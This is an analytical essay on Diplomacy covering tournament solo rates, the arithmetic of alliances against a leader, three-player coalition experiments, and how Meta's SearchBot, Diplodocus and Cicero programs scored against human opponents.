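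Very few games can decide a smaller event. Haver's *True North* (2026) reports that Robert Zahn won the 2026 Canadian championship with two board tops, at an event that counted each player's best two rounds out of three. An average player tops at least two boards out of three about 5.5% of the time, so in a field of 35 average players about two would do it by luck. One short event therefore can't establish that Zahn is much better than average, though he may well be, since Haver's *PrezCon Diplomacy Tournament 2026* reports that he had also won an award at another event for the best result with his country on all three of his boards.

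Longer competitions favour the best players more. The European Grand Prix ranked players on their results over a season of five to 15 events, and Maggi won eight of its 14 seasons between 2002 and 2015, against fields of 81 to 364 people. This is consistent with a topping rate of 35.5%, because a moderate advantage on each board adds up over many boards. The season ranking may also have rewarded people who travelled to more events, which could explain part of Maggi's dominance.

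The newer online events, where players negotiate by voice, have produced as many different winners as the World Championship. Three annual competitions of this kind awarded 18 titles to 14 people from the 2020 season to early 2026. The same people often reach the top places without winning. Nicolas Taillet, for instance, finished first and then second twice in three consecutive seasons of the Virtual Diplomacy League.

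Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind the Diplomacy program Cicero, won the world title in San Francisco in 2025. He had finished third in the Virtual Diplomacy Championship the year before and reached the final of a leading invitational tournament in 2023. He won the title as a human player, and one title is too few to estimate his win rate. It does show that someone who had studied the game through a program could beat a strong field in person, though he might have done so without that experience. Athens was chosen to host the 2026 championship, and the prize list had no winner for it as of March 2026.

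### Solos in online and e-mail games

Individual solo rates have to come from games without a clock. The Diplomacy Skill Index ranks players by average points per game, and its combined list covers 749 e-mail games with and without press. Of these games, 48.6% ended in solos, so the average starting player soloed in 6.9% of them. The top 20 players had 58 solos from 147 games, or 39%, more than five times the average.

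That figure overstates how good they were, because these 20 are the top of an index that ranked 2,257 people by the same results. Two of them had played only two games and soloed in both. An average player would do that about once in 200 attempts, and the index included hundreds of people with very few games. It reduced the ratings of anyone with fewer than six completed games, but evidently not enough to keep such records out of the top 20.

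Conrad Minshall and Jamie Dreier have the longest records in the top 20, at 19 games each. Minshall, who compiled the index, had ten solos, nine of them in 18 no-press games. The 95% interval for his no-press solo rate is 29% to 71%, and even the low end is about three times the no-press average of 9.9%. His opponents couldn't send messages to arrange a defence, which may have helped him, but 18 games are too few to test the idea. Dreier had only three solos but shared in 12 draws and was never eliminated. Under draw-size scoring, his results would be worth 38% of a game on average, slightly more than Maggi's topping rate.

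Dreier's record helps make sense of a complaint about webDiplomacy. In December 2020 a participant in *All Diplomacy Scoring Stinks* wrote that players with "10% win rates" were at the top of the site's full-press Ghost Rating, and called this a joke. The participant blamed the rating formula and draw-size scoring for rewarding people who cautiously force a four-way draw, but gave no data, so we should treat the 10% as a rough impression.

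If it is right, 10% is still well above average. About 20% of high-stakes full-press games with draw-size scoring ended in solos, so an average player at those tables soloed in 2.9% of games. A leader who solos in 10% wins more than three times as often. If draws affected all seven players equally, this leader would have won about half of the solos, which corresponds to a strength ratio of 5.8. In ordinary full-press games under the same scoring, 42% ended in solos, so the same 10% would give a ratio of 1.9. Leaders presumably meet strong opponents more often than most members do, but without their game lists we can't say which comparison is closer.

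Public profiles don't settle the matter. A member called Salmaneser, whom webDiplomacy ranks 1,286th in full press, has won 21% of 271 games, twice the rate that the complaint attributes to the leaders. But that total covers every type of game since Salmaneser joined in 2006. At least half of the games ended in a win for somebody, since Salmaneser either won or survived another player's win in 137 of them. Solos were much easier to get in those conditions than in high-stakes games under draw-size scoring. Profiles can also include games that show little about skill against humans, such as the unranked bot game on another webDiplomacy member's list. A fair check would use only the leaders' ranked full-press games.

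Players in a game among the site's highest-rated members gave better support for the complaint about caution. One of them, ben9990, felt that most had never tried to win and had aimed for a draw among three or four. Another, Dejan, largely agreed that they were cautious but gave a different reason. He wrote that everyone took fewer risks than usual because there were so many good opponents, and that they became more careful as the game went on because they didn't want to lose what they had gained.

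Yonni, a third player, admitted to being cautious but denied that the scoring was responsible. The others could easily have eliminated two survivors, including Yonni, to get a three-way draw and more rating points, but had not. This is one game, and the people describing it were defending their own play. But if it was typical, the leaders missed some solos because they never tried for them, rather than because rivals stopped them.

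## When rivals stop a leader, and how some leaders still win

Opponents in Diplomacy often combine against a leader, but not reliably. If they always combined in time, almost every game would end in a draw. Hucknall argued in *A Diplomacy Game Should Always Result In A Draw* that this should happen if nobody drops out and all seven players pursue their own best result. Calhamer, in *Objectives Other Than Winning*, thought that best play would probably lead to a draw from the great majority of positions. In practice, roughly 20% to 70% of online games end in a solo win, depending on the players and the rules. The Diplomatic Pouch reports a solo rate of about 39% even in e-mail games with experienced players, compared with 45% in all e-mail games.

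Players' accounts of their own games suggest that rivals succeed in stopping a leader when four conditions hold. The other players see the threat while they can still stop it. They can reach the leader, or at least the provinces the leader has to break through. They trust one another enough to turn their units away from each other. And everyone whose help is essential gains more by stopping the leader than by letting the leader win. Nobody seems to have tested these conditions statistically, so they are best treated as a way of sorting the cases.

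### A leader held at sixteen centres

Three of the five survivors of a webDiplomacy game described it in *How often do games draw?*. It seems to have been a no-press game with draw-size scoring. The player anlari, as Turkey, grew to 16 centres, two short of the 18 needed for a solo win. According to jasnah, who played one of the other powers, Turkey met little resistance up to that point, partly because other players found the threat of a Turkish solo useful. The four other survivors acted late, but by 1909 they had formed a stalemate line that Turkey could not break.

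anlari then pulled the Turkish units back, a little further each time. The idea was to make the others feel safe enough to move again. They might eliminate one of their own number, or they might attack Turkey and take some of its centres, which would have reopened the game. They did neither. Eliminating Germany would have required jasnah's help, and jasnah refused on principle. teccles, the member who counted the site's draws, was playing Germany and felt fairly sure that the neighbours were about to attack. Many players who thought so would have thrown the game to Turkey, in teccles's view, but teccles kept defending. anlari would not vote for a draw until the site's moderators insisted on one.

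All four conditions held here, though some only just. When the other players finally reacted, they could still form a line because Turkey had not advanced far enough to stop them. Each stood to get a fifth of the points from the draw and nothing from a Turkish solo. Trust was the weak point, because players could not send messages to promise anything. jasnah attributed the restraint to being "a naive pacifist", which players cannot normally count on in an ally.

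### Seeing the threat and getting to it

Yonkoski's *The Grand Alliance* examines why stop-the-leader alliances form and why they fail, using his own games and other players' end-of-game statements. He defines a grand alliance as one that needs every member, so the leader wins if anyone refuses to join. He guesses that a significant fraction of solo wins happen because the losers failed to form one. His examples probably include too many failures, because some came from a list of games that ended in solo wins.

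In two of these games Austria kept trying to eliminate smaller powers when it should have turned on England, and England won both. Yonkoski attributes this to momentum. A player who has spent six game-years trying to destroy Turkey, and is two moves from succeeding, finds it hard to stop and accept Turkey as an ally. In one of the two games England came from behind. It eliminated the powers it was already fighting, made no new enemies, and overtook another power that everyone had been watching. Calhamer thought that players nearly always agree to the grand alliance too late.

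The number of centres can be a poor warning, too. A Diplomatic Pouch article that collects advice from players with many solos claims that a leader who has taken the hard centres first and left the easy ones for the end can already be unstoppable at 14. The Diplomatic Pouch also carries an account by a player who took over a four-centre Germany and later went from 12 centres to 20 in one game year, so opponents who waited for Germany to reach 16 before uniting would have been too late.

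In Diplomacy, whether rivals can stop a leader depends on the map. The most important stalemate positions form around a line that separates 17 northern and western centres from 17 southern and eastern ones. Thirteen units in the right places can hold the northern side. A leader who takes every centre on one side still needs one on the other to win. *Winning Diplomacy* advises players to cross the line early, even if that weakens them elsewhere, because by the time they have 16 centres their rivals will probably have blocked the way.

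Burton found that in e-mail games, most solos are concentrated on the winner's own side of the line. Russia is the exception because it starts with centres on both sides. Its solos also come a year or two earlier than those of the other powers. Burton also calculated how often each power solos in games where some other power survives.

| Power | Solo rate in all games | If a distant power survives | If a nearby power survives |
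|---|---|---|---|
| England | 7.0% | 11.0% (Austria) | 3.0% (Germany) |
| France | 10.3% | 15.4% (Turkey) | 3.2% (England) |
| Germany | 8.0% | 12.6% (Turkey) | 3.3% (England) |
| Turkey | 8.3% | 13.3% (England) | 1.9% (Austria) |

Burton attributes the higher rates to a spoiler effect. If Turkey collapses, some of Germany's neighbours grow by taking Turkey's centres and can then hold Germany back, whereas an active Turkey keeps them busy. He concludes that Germany has a reason to help Turkey survive. This fits Pulsipher's point that players who can't reach the leader distract the ones who can.

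But the figures don't establish it, because they depend on how the game ended. Germany's solo rate in games where Turkey survives is 1.6 times its overall rate. Mathematically, this is equivalent to Turkey being 1.6 times as likely to survive when Germany solos as it is overall. That could be true even if Turkey did nothing for Germany. Germany usually wins with northern centres, so it doesn't need to conquer Turkey, and its solo ends the game before anyone else can. A better test would take games in which Germany had, say, ten centres in 1906, and compare how often it went on to solo when Turkey was strong at that date with how often it did when Turkey was weak.

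Allies can sometimes bring a distant player into the fight against a leader. In a game that Yonkoski played, England had betrayed him and jumped to 14 centres, and Turkey had no route to the front. The other allies asked Turkey to put its units where they threatened nobody, and eventually carried a Turkish army by sea to Marseilles. Yonkoski warns that an ally with nothing to do is the most likely to listen to the leader's offers.

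### The defector's sum

Members of an alliance can also gain at each other's expense. Suppose four players are about to share a draw, one of them is a leader close to a solo, and two of the others could eliminate the smallest survivor first. Under draw-size scoring this whittling raises each remaining share from 0.25 to 0.33. The danger is that the units they send against the victim leave a gap, the leader breaks through, and everyone else gets nothing. If q is the added risk of a solo, the attempt is worth

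(1 − q) / 3,

which is more than 0.25 only if q is below 25%. The general rule is that reducing a draw from n players to n − 1 pays when the added risk is below 1/n. The limit is therefore 20% for a five-way draw and 33% for a three-way draw, so a given risk is easier to justify as the alliance gets smaller.

This version of the calculation assumes that the attempt ends in either an elimination or a solo. If it could also fail and leave the four-way draw intact, an elimination would have to be more than three times as likely as a solo for the attempt to be worthwhile, because each defector gains a twelfth of a game from an elimination and loses a quarter from a solo.

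RoganJosh made a similar calculation in *How often do games draw?* by counting guesses. If the leader needs one correct fifty-fifty guess to win, the risk is 50% and the others should leave their small ally alone. If the leader needs two, the risk is 25% and they break even. With three, it is 12.5% and they should attack. The odds are made up, and nobody in the discussion had counted how often whittling leads to a solo. But the same reasoning explains what anlari was doing with Turkey. Attacking Germany was less risky with the Turkish units far from the line, and in a five-way draw the attack was worthwhile if the risk was below 20%.

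The calculation changes under sum-of-squares scoring. Suppose a leader has 16 centres and the rivals have 8, 6 and 4. If the two larger rivals split the smallest one's centres, the score of the player with 8 rises from 0.17 to 0.24, which justifies a risk of up to 28%. The score of the player with 6 rises from 0.10 to 0.15, which justifies up to 36%. Even taking one centre from the player with 6, without eliminating anyone, justifies a risk of 20% for the player with 8, but none under draw-size scoring. In a position like this one, sum-of-squares scoring therefore gives the defenders more reason to take centres from each other than draw-size scoring does. That may have contributed to the slightly higher solo rate that jasnah reported for no-press games under sum-of-squares scoring.

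The victim's reaction adds to the risk. A player facing elimination gets nothing whether the others draw without them or the leader wins, so they lose nothing by threatening to help the leader. In one game Yonkoski describes, a replacement player took over England and saw that France, Germany and Turkey meant to eliminate it and share a three-way draw. The new player immediately began helping Turkey win. Once France and Germany realised that Turkey would win, they guaranteed England a place in the draw in return for its help.

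Experienced players disagree about whether talking makes whittling safer. RoganJosh thinks it does, because the defectors can coordinate their moves and set conditions for the leader. He advises against ever whittling in no-press games, where players can't talk. teccles thinks talking makes whittling riskier, because the likely victim can insist beforehand that each partner commit as few units as possible to the defence and keep them where they pose no threat.

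A larger alliance also has more possible defectors. Suppose that four players are all essential to the defence and each independently cooperates 90% of the time. The alliance holds 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With two essential players it holds 81% of the time, and with four players of whom any three are enough, 95%. Extra members therefore strengthen an alliance if it can spare some of them, but weaken it if it needs them all. In Diplomacy it often needs them all, because the number of centres is fixed. The opponents of a 17-centre leader have at most 17 units between them, so dividing those units among more players adds no strength to the defence and means that more people have to agree.

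An alliance can stop the leader and still lose the game to another player. In Yonkoski's game, the alliance against England pushed the English back until they no longer threatened to win, and then most of its members attacked each other on the same move. A different power went on to win a solo. The game would count as a solo in any of the statistics, even though the alliance had stopped England.

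### What stopping the leader is worth

Calhamer feared that players would have less reason to unite against a leader if draws lost value. He also warned that if a draw were worth too much, three or four players might work from the start to eliminate everyone else and share the points, without trying to weaken each other. He thought such players would get better than average results until others noticed what they were doing, but would rarely win anything important. A site that rewards draws well could therefore have a high draw rate even if its players seldom needed to stop anyone from winning.

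He was also writing against a school of players who counted a "strong second", such as finishing behind the winner with ten centres, as better than a draw. Calhamer called such a player "the knocked-out bottom of the jug that might have contained the leader". A leader can get these players' help by helping them finish second, which, unlike a draw, still leaves the leader with the win.

In one postal game he describes, the leader had 17 centres, the second player 11 and the third 6. The second player could have secured second place by handing the leader one centre, but cared only about winning or drawing. The third would have been happy with second place but could not get it, because any attack on the second player would have given the leader the game. The two combined and, after several moves, forced a three-way draw. If the second player had valued second place as much as the third did,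 the leader would probably have won.

Small powers also need an offer before they will join an alliance against the leader. Yonkoski describes a game in which Turkey helped Russia to a solo win because Turkey wanted above all to survive. Turkey would have joined an alliance against Russia in exchange for a share of the draw, but nobody asked it to. He calls a small power that helps the leader in order to survive a janissary, and advises the other players to match the leader's offer. They have the better argument because they want a draw, which the small power can share, while the leader wants to win alone.

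Players care about more than points, and they may be too angry with one another to combine against a leader even when they rationally should. In another of his games, Italy was about to win, and Austria, France and Germany were all inclined to let it in order to punish one another. Yonkoski, who was playing France, put together an alliance against Italy on the last move at which it could still work. A leader who has stayed on good terms with everybody benefits from this anger without doing anything more.

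Cohen, in *The Soloist Manifesto*, accepts most of this reasoning but draws the opposite lesson. He regards any result short of a solo as a failure and thinks players who care about draws or survival are easier to manipulate, because a leader can keep offering them those things. He would rather have one solo and nine eliminations than ten draws among two or three players. Under draw-size scoring, the solo and eliminations would average 0.1 of a game's points, while the draws would average at least 0.33, so his advice suits people who don't mind scoring far fewer points. If every player took it literally, those who could no longer win would have little reason to stop a leader's solo, although Cohen allows that they might do so as a secondary goal.

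### When only three players remain

*The Endgame in Diplomacy*, Nelson's summary of an e-mail discussion, includes some counts of finished games that bear on whether a leader does better against many opponents or few. One participant, Douglas Van Belle, said his research indicated that games almost always end in a draw once only three players are left, but that draws are much less common with four. He thought wins were most common when five or more players were still on the board a few moves before the end.

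Nelson checked this against his database of 260 internet games. Of these, 105 ended in a win, 39 in a two-way draw and 68 in a three-way draw, so the other 48 must have been draws among four or more players. He assumed that every draw included all the survivors, as the house rules required. His elimination figures then give these results.

| Players left at the end | Wins | Draws | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
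| Two | 5 | 39 | 11% |
| Three | 37 | 68 | 35% |
| Four or more | 63 | 48 | 57% |

Nelson's estimate excludes 14 games in which the others conceded before the winner had 18 centres. That leaves 36 wins and all 107 two-way and three-way draws as games that must have passed through a stage with three players. So about 75% of the games that got down to three players ended in a draw, or 72% if we include the concessions. Among all 260 games, 60% ended in a draw.

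Dan Shoham, the third participant, disagreed with Van Belle. He looked at ten of his own wins and found that only two had five or more players left within a year of the end. If he ignored powers with one or two centres, none of the ten had five or more in the last two years. He also argued that most wins pass through a stage with three players, but in Nelson's data only 40% did. Nelson pointed out that Shoham's games might reflect how Shoham plays. Ten wins by one person are weak evidence about other players, although they show that a good player can win against a few large opponents.

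Only 23 of the 105 wins, or 22%, ended with at least five players on the board. These final counts can't settle the question about five or more players, because some powers may disappear in the last few moves. Van Belle argued that the year before the win matters more than the end, since that is when the others decide whether to resist. The share of wins with at least five players could be a good deal higher if counted in that year.

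The pattern in the table also has two possible causes. One is that small alliances are better at stopping leaders. With three players left, each of the two behind knows that the leader will win unless he helps, whereas with five, each can hope that somebody else will stop the leader. The other is that games lose players as they go on. A leader who wins in 1907 leaves many survivors, while a game that nobody can win continues until the larger powers have eliminated all but three players. Draws would then be more common among games with few survivors even if the size of the alliance made no difference. To separate the two causes, a study would have to follow games from the moment a player reached, say, 14 centres and compare how often that player won against two, three or four opponents.

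Winners seem to finish with very few centres to spare. Of the 91 who reached 18 centres, 57 had exactly 18 and another 25 had 19. Denying the leader one or two centres in the final year would have prolonged 90% of these games, though perhaps only by a turn or two.

### How soloists keep their opponents apart

Successful soloists mostly advise preventing an alliance before it forms. The Diplomatic Pouch notes that some players avoid growing fast so that they don't become the target of one. They let somebody else look dangerous, as England did when it overtook the power that everyone was watching. In a more extreme case, Germany jumped within a year from 12 centres, well short of a solo, to a winning 20.

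Much of the rest of the advice concerns personal relations. The Diplomatic Pouch's collection recommends talking to all the players, staying friendly with them and encouraging them to distrust each other. It suggests waiting for two players to start feuding and then attacking somewhere else, because those two are unlikely to both join an alliance against the leader. It also recommends finding a "flunky", a junior ally who acts against their own country's interests. The leader gives this ally an occasional centre and tells them how well they will do by finishing second. In return, the ally passes on other players' messages about the leader and stays out of any alliance against them. People who have given up on winning are good candidates, especially if they want revenge on somebody.

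If the defence needs every opponent, a leader can break it by winning over just one. The article's writer played France against Russia and Italy in what looked like a secure three-way stalemate, and first offered each of them centres to betray the other, but they refused. France then withdrew, let Italy take Marseilles, and falsely told Russia that Italy had changed sides and received Marseilles as part of the bargain. Russia declared war on Italy, and Italy agreed to try for a two-way draw with France. A few game-years later, France betrayed Italy and was about to take the eighteenth centre. The same manoeuvre failed for anlari, but here France used messages to mislead Russia about the retreat.

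A leader can also exploit whittling, the practice of cutting small powers out of a draw. In *Whittling the Draw Size and the Win Only School*, Birsan describes his ideal position, in which the leader faces one large opponent and several small ones, such as 15 centres against 10, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The leader encourages the player with 10 to cut the small powers out of the draw, then truthfully warns them that their protector plans to do this. The small powers now expect nothing from the alliance, and some would rather lose to a winner than be left out of a draw. If the first victim doesn't change sides, the leader points to what happened and approaches the next. Birsan therefore wants his largest opponent to believe in smaller draws, and wants everyone to know it.

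He also says that only one of his two-way draws in 42 years came from a real 17–17 stalemate, and that in all the others the players agreed to a draw when they could have fought on. If that is typical, many of Nelson's 39 two-way draws may have happened because a strong player chose to spare an ally rather than because a win was impossible.

Conrad Minshall, whose record in e-mail games was among the best, chose a riskier plan for an invitational game against strong opponents. He wrote in his notes that he wanted a lot of chaos and wanted to keep all the players in the game. He planned to pursue several possible alliances at once, get down to two players and then outwit his partner. He won. His plan fits Burton's suggestion that distant survivors are useful and Van Belle's view that wins are easier on a crowded board, but one game isn't enough to show that it is the best approach.

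Shoham put more weight on attitude. He told other players they must be convinced that a solo is the only logical outcome of a game, because otherwise they won't take the risks a solo requires. The Diplomatic Pouch credits him with soloing in half of his games but doesn't give the number of games. *Winning Diplomacy* makes a similar argument about what it calls draw-forcing choices, small mid-game decisions that push the game towards a stalemate. It estimates that competitive players who refuse to settle for a draw can solo in 10% to 15% of full-press games, and the most dangerous players in 25% or more, compared with an average of about 4%.

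All of this advice comes from people who won. Players who followed it and lost were less likely to write about it, so we can't tell how much any of these methods improves a player's chances. But the methods are consistent with the accounts of failed alliances, which come mainly from players who opposed the leader. Those players remembered noticing the leader late, being too angry to cooperate and failing to offer a small power a reason to help.

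### Experiments with three players

Laboratory studies remove most of what makes Diplomacy hard to interpret. In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory that predicts which two players in a group of three will combine, based on each player's strength. According to Shenoy's *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (1978), the theory assumes that players differ in strength, that a stronger player can control a weaker one, and that everyone wants to control as many of the others as possible. It also assumes that a pair's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, and that if a strong player tries to force a weak one into a bad alliance, the weak one will look for a better alliance in order to resist.

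| Strengths of A, B and C | Alliance that Caplow expected |
|---|---|
| All equal | Any pair |
| A strongest, B and C equal and together stronger than A | B and C |
| A weakest, B and C equal | A with either |
| All different (A strongest), B and C together stronger than A | C with either |
| A stronger than B and C together | None |
| A exactly as strong as B and C together | A with either |

The theory predicts that weaker players may join the strongest player instead of uniting against them. Suppose players A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. C would control only the excluded player in either pair, so C is equally willing to join A or B. B would control only C by joining A, but would control both other players by joining C, so B prefers C. C should therefore pair with either A or B, and A is left out in only one of those two outcomes. If A is stronger than B and C combined, resisting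 is pointless, as it is for Diplomacy players who unite after the leader already has a forced win.

In 1957 the psychologist Edgar Vinacke and his colleague Arkoff reported results from a simple board game in which three unequal players raced for a prize. *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions* (Vinacke and Gullickson, 1963) describes the rules. Each player draws a counter with a weight, such as 4, 3 or 2. The experimenter throws one die for everybody, and each player moves the number thrown times their weight. Without an alliance, the player with the largest weight must win. But any two players can combine their weights for the rest of the game, and they must agree on how to divide 100 points. In this series of studies, when the two weaker players together outweighed the strongest, they tended to combine against that player, although any pair would have won. When one player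 was stronger than both the others together, alliances were rare among college students, and the few that formed tended to include that player.

The 1963 study compared those students with children, using ten groups of each sex aged 7 to 8, ten of each sex aged 14 to 16, and 30 of each sex from the earlier work with students. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, 93% of the male student groups and 63% of the female student groups formed a two-player alliance in every game. Only 10% of the groups of youngest children did. Half of the youngest boys' groups and 90% of the youngest girls' groups played at least one game without any alliance, which gave the strongest player the win. Each of these categories had only ten groups, and the younger children added their weights to the die roll instead of multiplying, but the gap between them and the students is large.

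So people may have to learn to combine against a leader. Adults learned this easily in a game where the numbers on the counters made the threat obvious, every player was within reach and no ally could defect. But the figures for two-player alliances include alliances with the strongest player, so they overstate how often the other two combined against that player.

Later results were less consistent. Kline reviewed studies of groups with three different strengths, in which any two players could beat the third, and found evidence for two patterns. In some studies, the two weaker players united and divided the prize in proportion to their strengths. In others, all three pairs formed equally often and split the prize evenly, so the strongest player belonged to two-thirds of the winning pairs. Kline concluded that extraneous features of the experiments, including differences in the players' status,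 could have produced these results. The way experimenters present strength may therefore affect whether the strongest player becomes a target as much as strength itself does.

When players can break alliances, trust becomes a problem again. Suppose that none of three players is stronger than the other two together, and that two of them eliminate the third. The weaker survivor then faces a stronger opponent alone. A player who can foresee this should be wary of a strong partner and might do better to leave everyone in the game. Preston ran a three-player experiment in which players could abandon a coalition during the game. They did so in many games, though in most cases they found reasons to keep the coalition together. Players who joined the weaker of their two opponents scored higher than those who joined the stronger, but most began by choosing the stronger. Players whom Preston had encouraged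 to compete kept choosing the stronger, and those encouraged to cooperate moved only gradually towards the weaker.

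## Diplomacy programs at tables of humans

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Meta tested three Diplomacy programs in games where one program faced six humans. SearchBot, Diplodocus and Cicero each earned about 26% or 27% of the points, nearly twice an average player's 14.3%. Only the SearchBot paper reports the number of solo wins, which the program achieved in 14% of its games. All three programs played at about the level of a human expert, and their opponents didn't know which player was the program. The results are therefore weak evidence of how humans would treat a far stronger player they could identify.

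### Three programs, each against six humans

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained a neural network to imitate the moves in about 46,000 games from webDiplomacy. On each turn, their program, SearchBot, takes the orders that this network considers most likely for each of the seven players. It estimates how combinations of those orders would turn out if everyone then played like the humans in the data. It then computes an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only their own orders, and plays its own orders from that equilibrium.

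SearchBot played 116 anonymous no-press games on webDiplomacy. Most allowed 24 hours per turn and used draw-size scoring, and games commonly lasted a month or two. SearchBot averaged 26.6% of the points, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, and ranked 17th by Ghost-Rating among the site's 901 no-press players. The researchers fixed bugs and improved the program during the three months of testing, so these results come from several versions.

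SearchBot learned from human games, but many game programs learn by playing against themselves. In a two-player game like chess this can lead to unbeatable play. In a game with alliances, the program may instead learn conventions that humans don't share. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore trained Diplodocus by self-play with a penalty for departing from human habits. It values a strategy π at

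u(π) − λ × D(π, τ),

where u is the expected score, τ is a strategy that imitates humans, D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the cost of departing. When it predicts the other players, Diplodocus assumes a range of values for λ. For its own moves it uses a very low one, so it expects others to play roughly like humans while it mostly pursues its own score.

The researchers tested Diplodocus in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 humans, from beginners to experts. Two versions of Diplodocus and two older types of program played 50 games each, always one program against six humans. Turns lasted five minutes. Each game had a 20% chance of ending at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance each year after that, so players couldn't time a betrayal for the last turn. A contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Diplodocus-High had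 an average score of 27% and Diplodocus-Low 26%, both with a standard error of four points. They rated first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The human rated second averaged 25% over 13 games, and the researchers acknowledged that the margins were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans.

Cicero, which played with full press, combines a planner similar to that of Diplodocus with a language model trained on messages from 40,408 human games (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). The planner chooses moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to, and the language model writes a message that fits those moves. Filters then discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

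Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute turns and games of about two hours. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. It also won an eight-game league tournament, which ranked players by their best three games.

| | SearchBot | Diplodocus-High | Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 116 | 50 | 40 |
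| Messages | No press | No press | Full press |
| Time per turn | Mostly 24 hours | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Scoring of draws | Mostly draw-size | Sum-of-squares | By centres held |
| Were opponents told? | It played anonymously | Told that one player was a program, but not which | Not told for that game |
| Mean score | 26.6% | 27% | 25.8% |
| Mean score of its opponents | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
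| Rank | 17th of 901 | 1st of 43 | 2nd of 19 |
| Solos | 16 | Not in the paper | Not in the paper |

The opponents' mean adds no information beyond the program's own score, because the seven scores in a game always add up to 100%. If Cicero gets 25.8%, the six others share 74.2%, which is 12.4% each. The table's other two figures for opponents come from the same calculation. "More than double the human average" is therefore true of any program that scores above 25% in a seven-player game.

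### Why a 27% score is not a 27% win rate

SearchBot soloed in 16 of its 116 games, drew 43 and lost 57. Solos contributed 13.8 points of its 26.6% score, and draws contributed the other 12.8. Its 13.8% solo rate is slightly below the 14.3% baseline. But in the draw-size no-press games that teccles counted on the same site, an average player soloed in only 6.3% of games, or 4.6% at high stakes. SearchBot soloed two to three times as often, although with so few games its true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 21%.

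A mean score alone isn't enough to tell how a program got its points. Suppose a program plays ten games under sum-of-squares scoring. It solos once, for 1 point. Six games end in four-way draws with the centres split 12, 9, 7 and 6. The program has 12 centres in three of these draws, scoring 144/310 or 0.46 each time, and 6 centres in the other three, scoring 0.12 each time. It scores nothing in the last three games. Its total is 2.74 points, a mean score of 27%, but it soloed in 10% of its games and topped the board in 40%.

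Such a program could easily rank first, since its opponents average only 12%. Another program could score 27% by soloing in 27% of its games and losing the rest, or by taking a good share of many draws without ever soloing. A mean score gives only an upper limit on the solo rate, because each solo scores 100%. Cicero soloed in at most 10 of its 40 games, and Diplodocus-High in at most 13 of 50.

The example also shows why we can't compare these scores directly with the tournament records of the best humans. The imaginary program scored 27% but topped the board in 40% of games, more often than Maggi, who did so in 35.5%.

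SearchBot's results also depend on the scoring rule. When Gray and colleagues rescored all its games under sum-of-squares, its average score rose from 26.6% to 30.9%. Its average share of a draw rose from about 0.35 to 0.46, so it usually had more centres than the players it drew with. SearchBot had trained on sum-of-squares, which rewards having more centres in a draw, while most of its human opponents were playing under a rule that doesn't.

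If we treat a share of the points as a chance of winning, all three programs have a strength ratio of 2.1 or 2.2, a clear but moderate advantage equivalent to winning about 68% of two-player games. We would expect these scores if the programs were about twice as strong as their typical opponent and nobody singled them out, but also if they were stronger and the humans held them back.

### Did the humans attack the program because it was strong?

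Opponents could see how many centres the program had, but they couldn't attack it because of its reputation, since the players were anonymous. At a convention, opponents can recognise a famous player and take that player's reputation into account.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues made the players anonymous partly because they worried that the humans would try to eliminate the program together, regardless of its strength. At the start of a game, players have little reason to choose one target over another, so six strangers could easily agree to attack a known program. If humans did attack an identified program, we couldn't conclude that they were attacking it for being strong. To discourage collusion, the researchers also paid players by the hour instead of by results, which may have weakened the incentive to stop a leader.

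Time limits probably made a program harder to recognise. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues found no sign in the messages sent during Cicero's games that a player thought it was a program, though one person voiced a suspicion afterwards. Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans or sent messages that didn't fit the position on the board. The researchers suspected that it escaped notice because everyone was in a hurry and humans make similar mistakes. They thought longer negotiations would be a harder test.

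But short games can't fully explain the programs' success. SearchBot scored about as well as the other programs, even though most of its opponents had a day to think about each turn. The Diplodocus games were meant to run at least until the end of 1908, longer than any of the 2019 Carnage boards, so a leader had time to emerge and the other players had time to react. The time limit may even have prevented some Diplodocus solos, since an expert who reviewed its games thought it had run out of time to complete a few wins.

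SearchBot's results with different countries are a rough test of whether humans held it back. Austria, Germany and Italy are in the middle of the map, where most of the other players can reach them. If opponents combined against SearchBot whenever it did well, it should have done worst with those countries. It averaged 33% with them and 22% with the other four, while humans in the site's older games had done slightly worse in the middle than elsewhere. An 11-point gap could arise by chance about one time in eleven, so this is only weak evidence against effective leader-bashing. SearchBot may also just be better at the complicated tactics the central countries require.

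Individual games show both outcomes. Andrew Goff, the three-time world champion, commented on seven of SearchBot's games for the paper. As Russia, SearchBot had seven centres by the end of the first year. Goff expected everyone to move against it, and by 1905 he considered its position awful, although it later recovered. As England, it reached 15 centres. Goff thought the game should have been a draw at that point, but Turkey attacked Italy instead of helping to hold the line, and SearchBot soloed. He also blamed a Turkish attack on a neighbour for SearchBot's solo as Germany. In both solos, one defender attacked another at the wrong moment, as happens in games between humans. The paper describes the seven games as a selection of interesting ones, so we can't use them to estimate how often humans combined.

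Opponents also responded to how a program treated them. *DORA*, one of the older types of program in the Diplodocus tournament, had learned entirely by self-play, without human data. The same method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy. Against six humans, DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of 43. One expert reviewer explained that it did badly because it tended to attack too many players at once, without considering that this would turn them against it. DORA was the weakest program in the tournament, yet it is perhaps the clearest case in these tests of a program that suffered because humans opposed it.

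DORA may have done poorly partly because opponents recognized it. Players knew that a program was present, and one reviewer found its play very non-human. All three reviewers picked a version of Diplodocus as the most human-like program. However, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players avoid, such as playing Germany mainly as a naval power. An attentive opponent might have recognized it from such moves.

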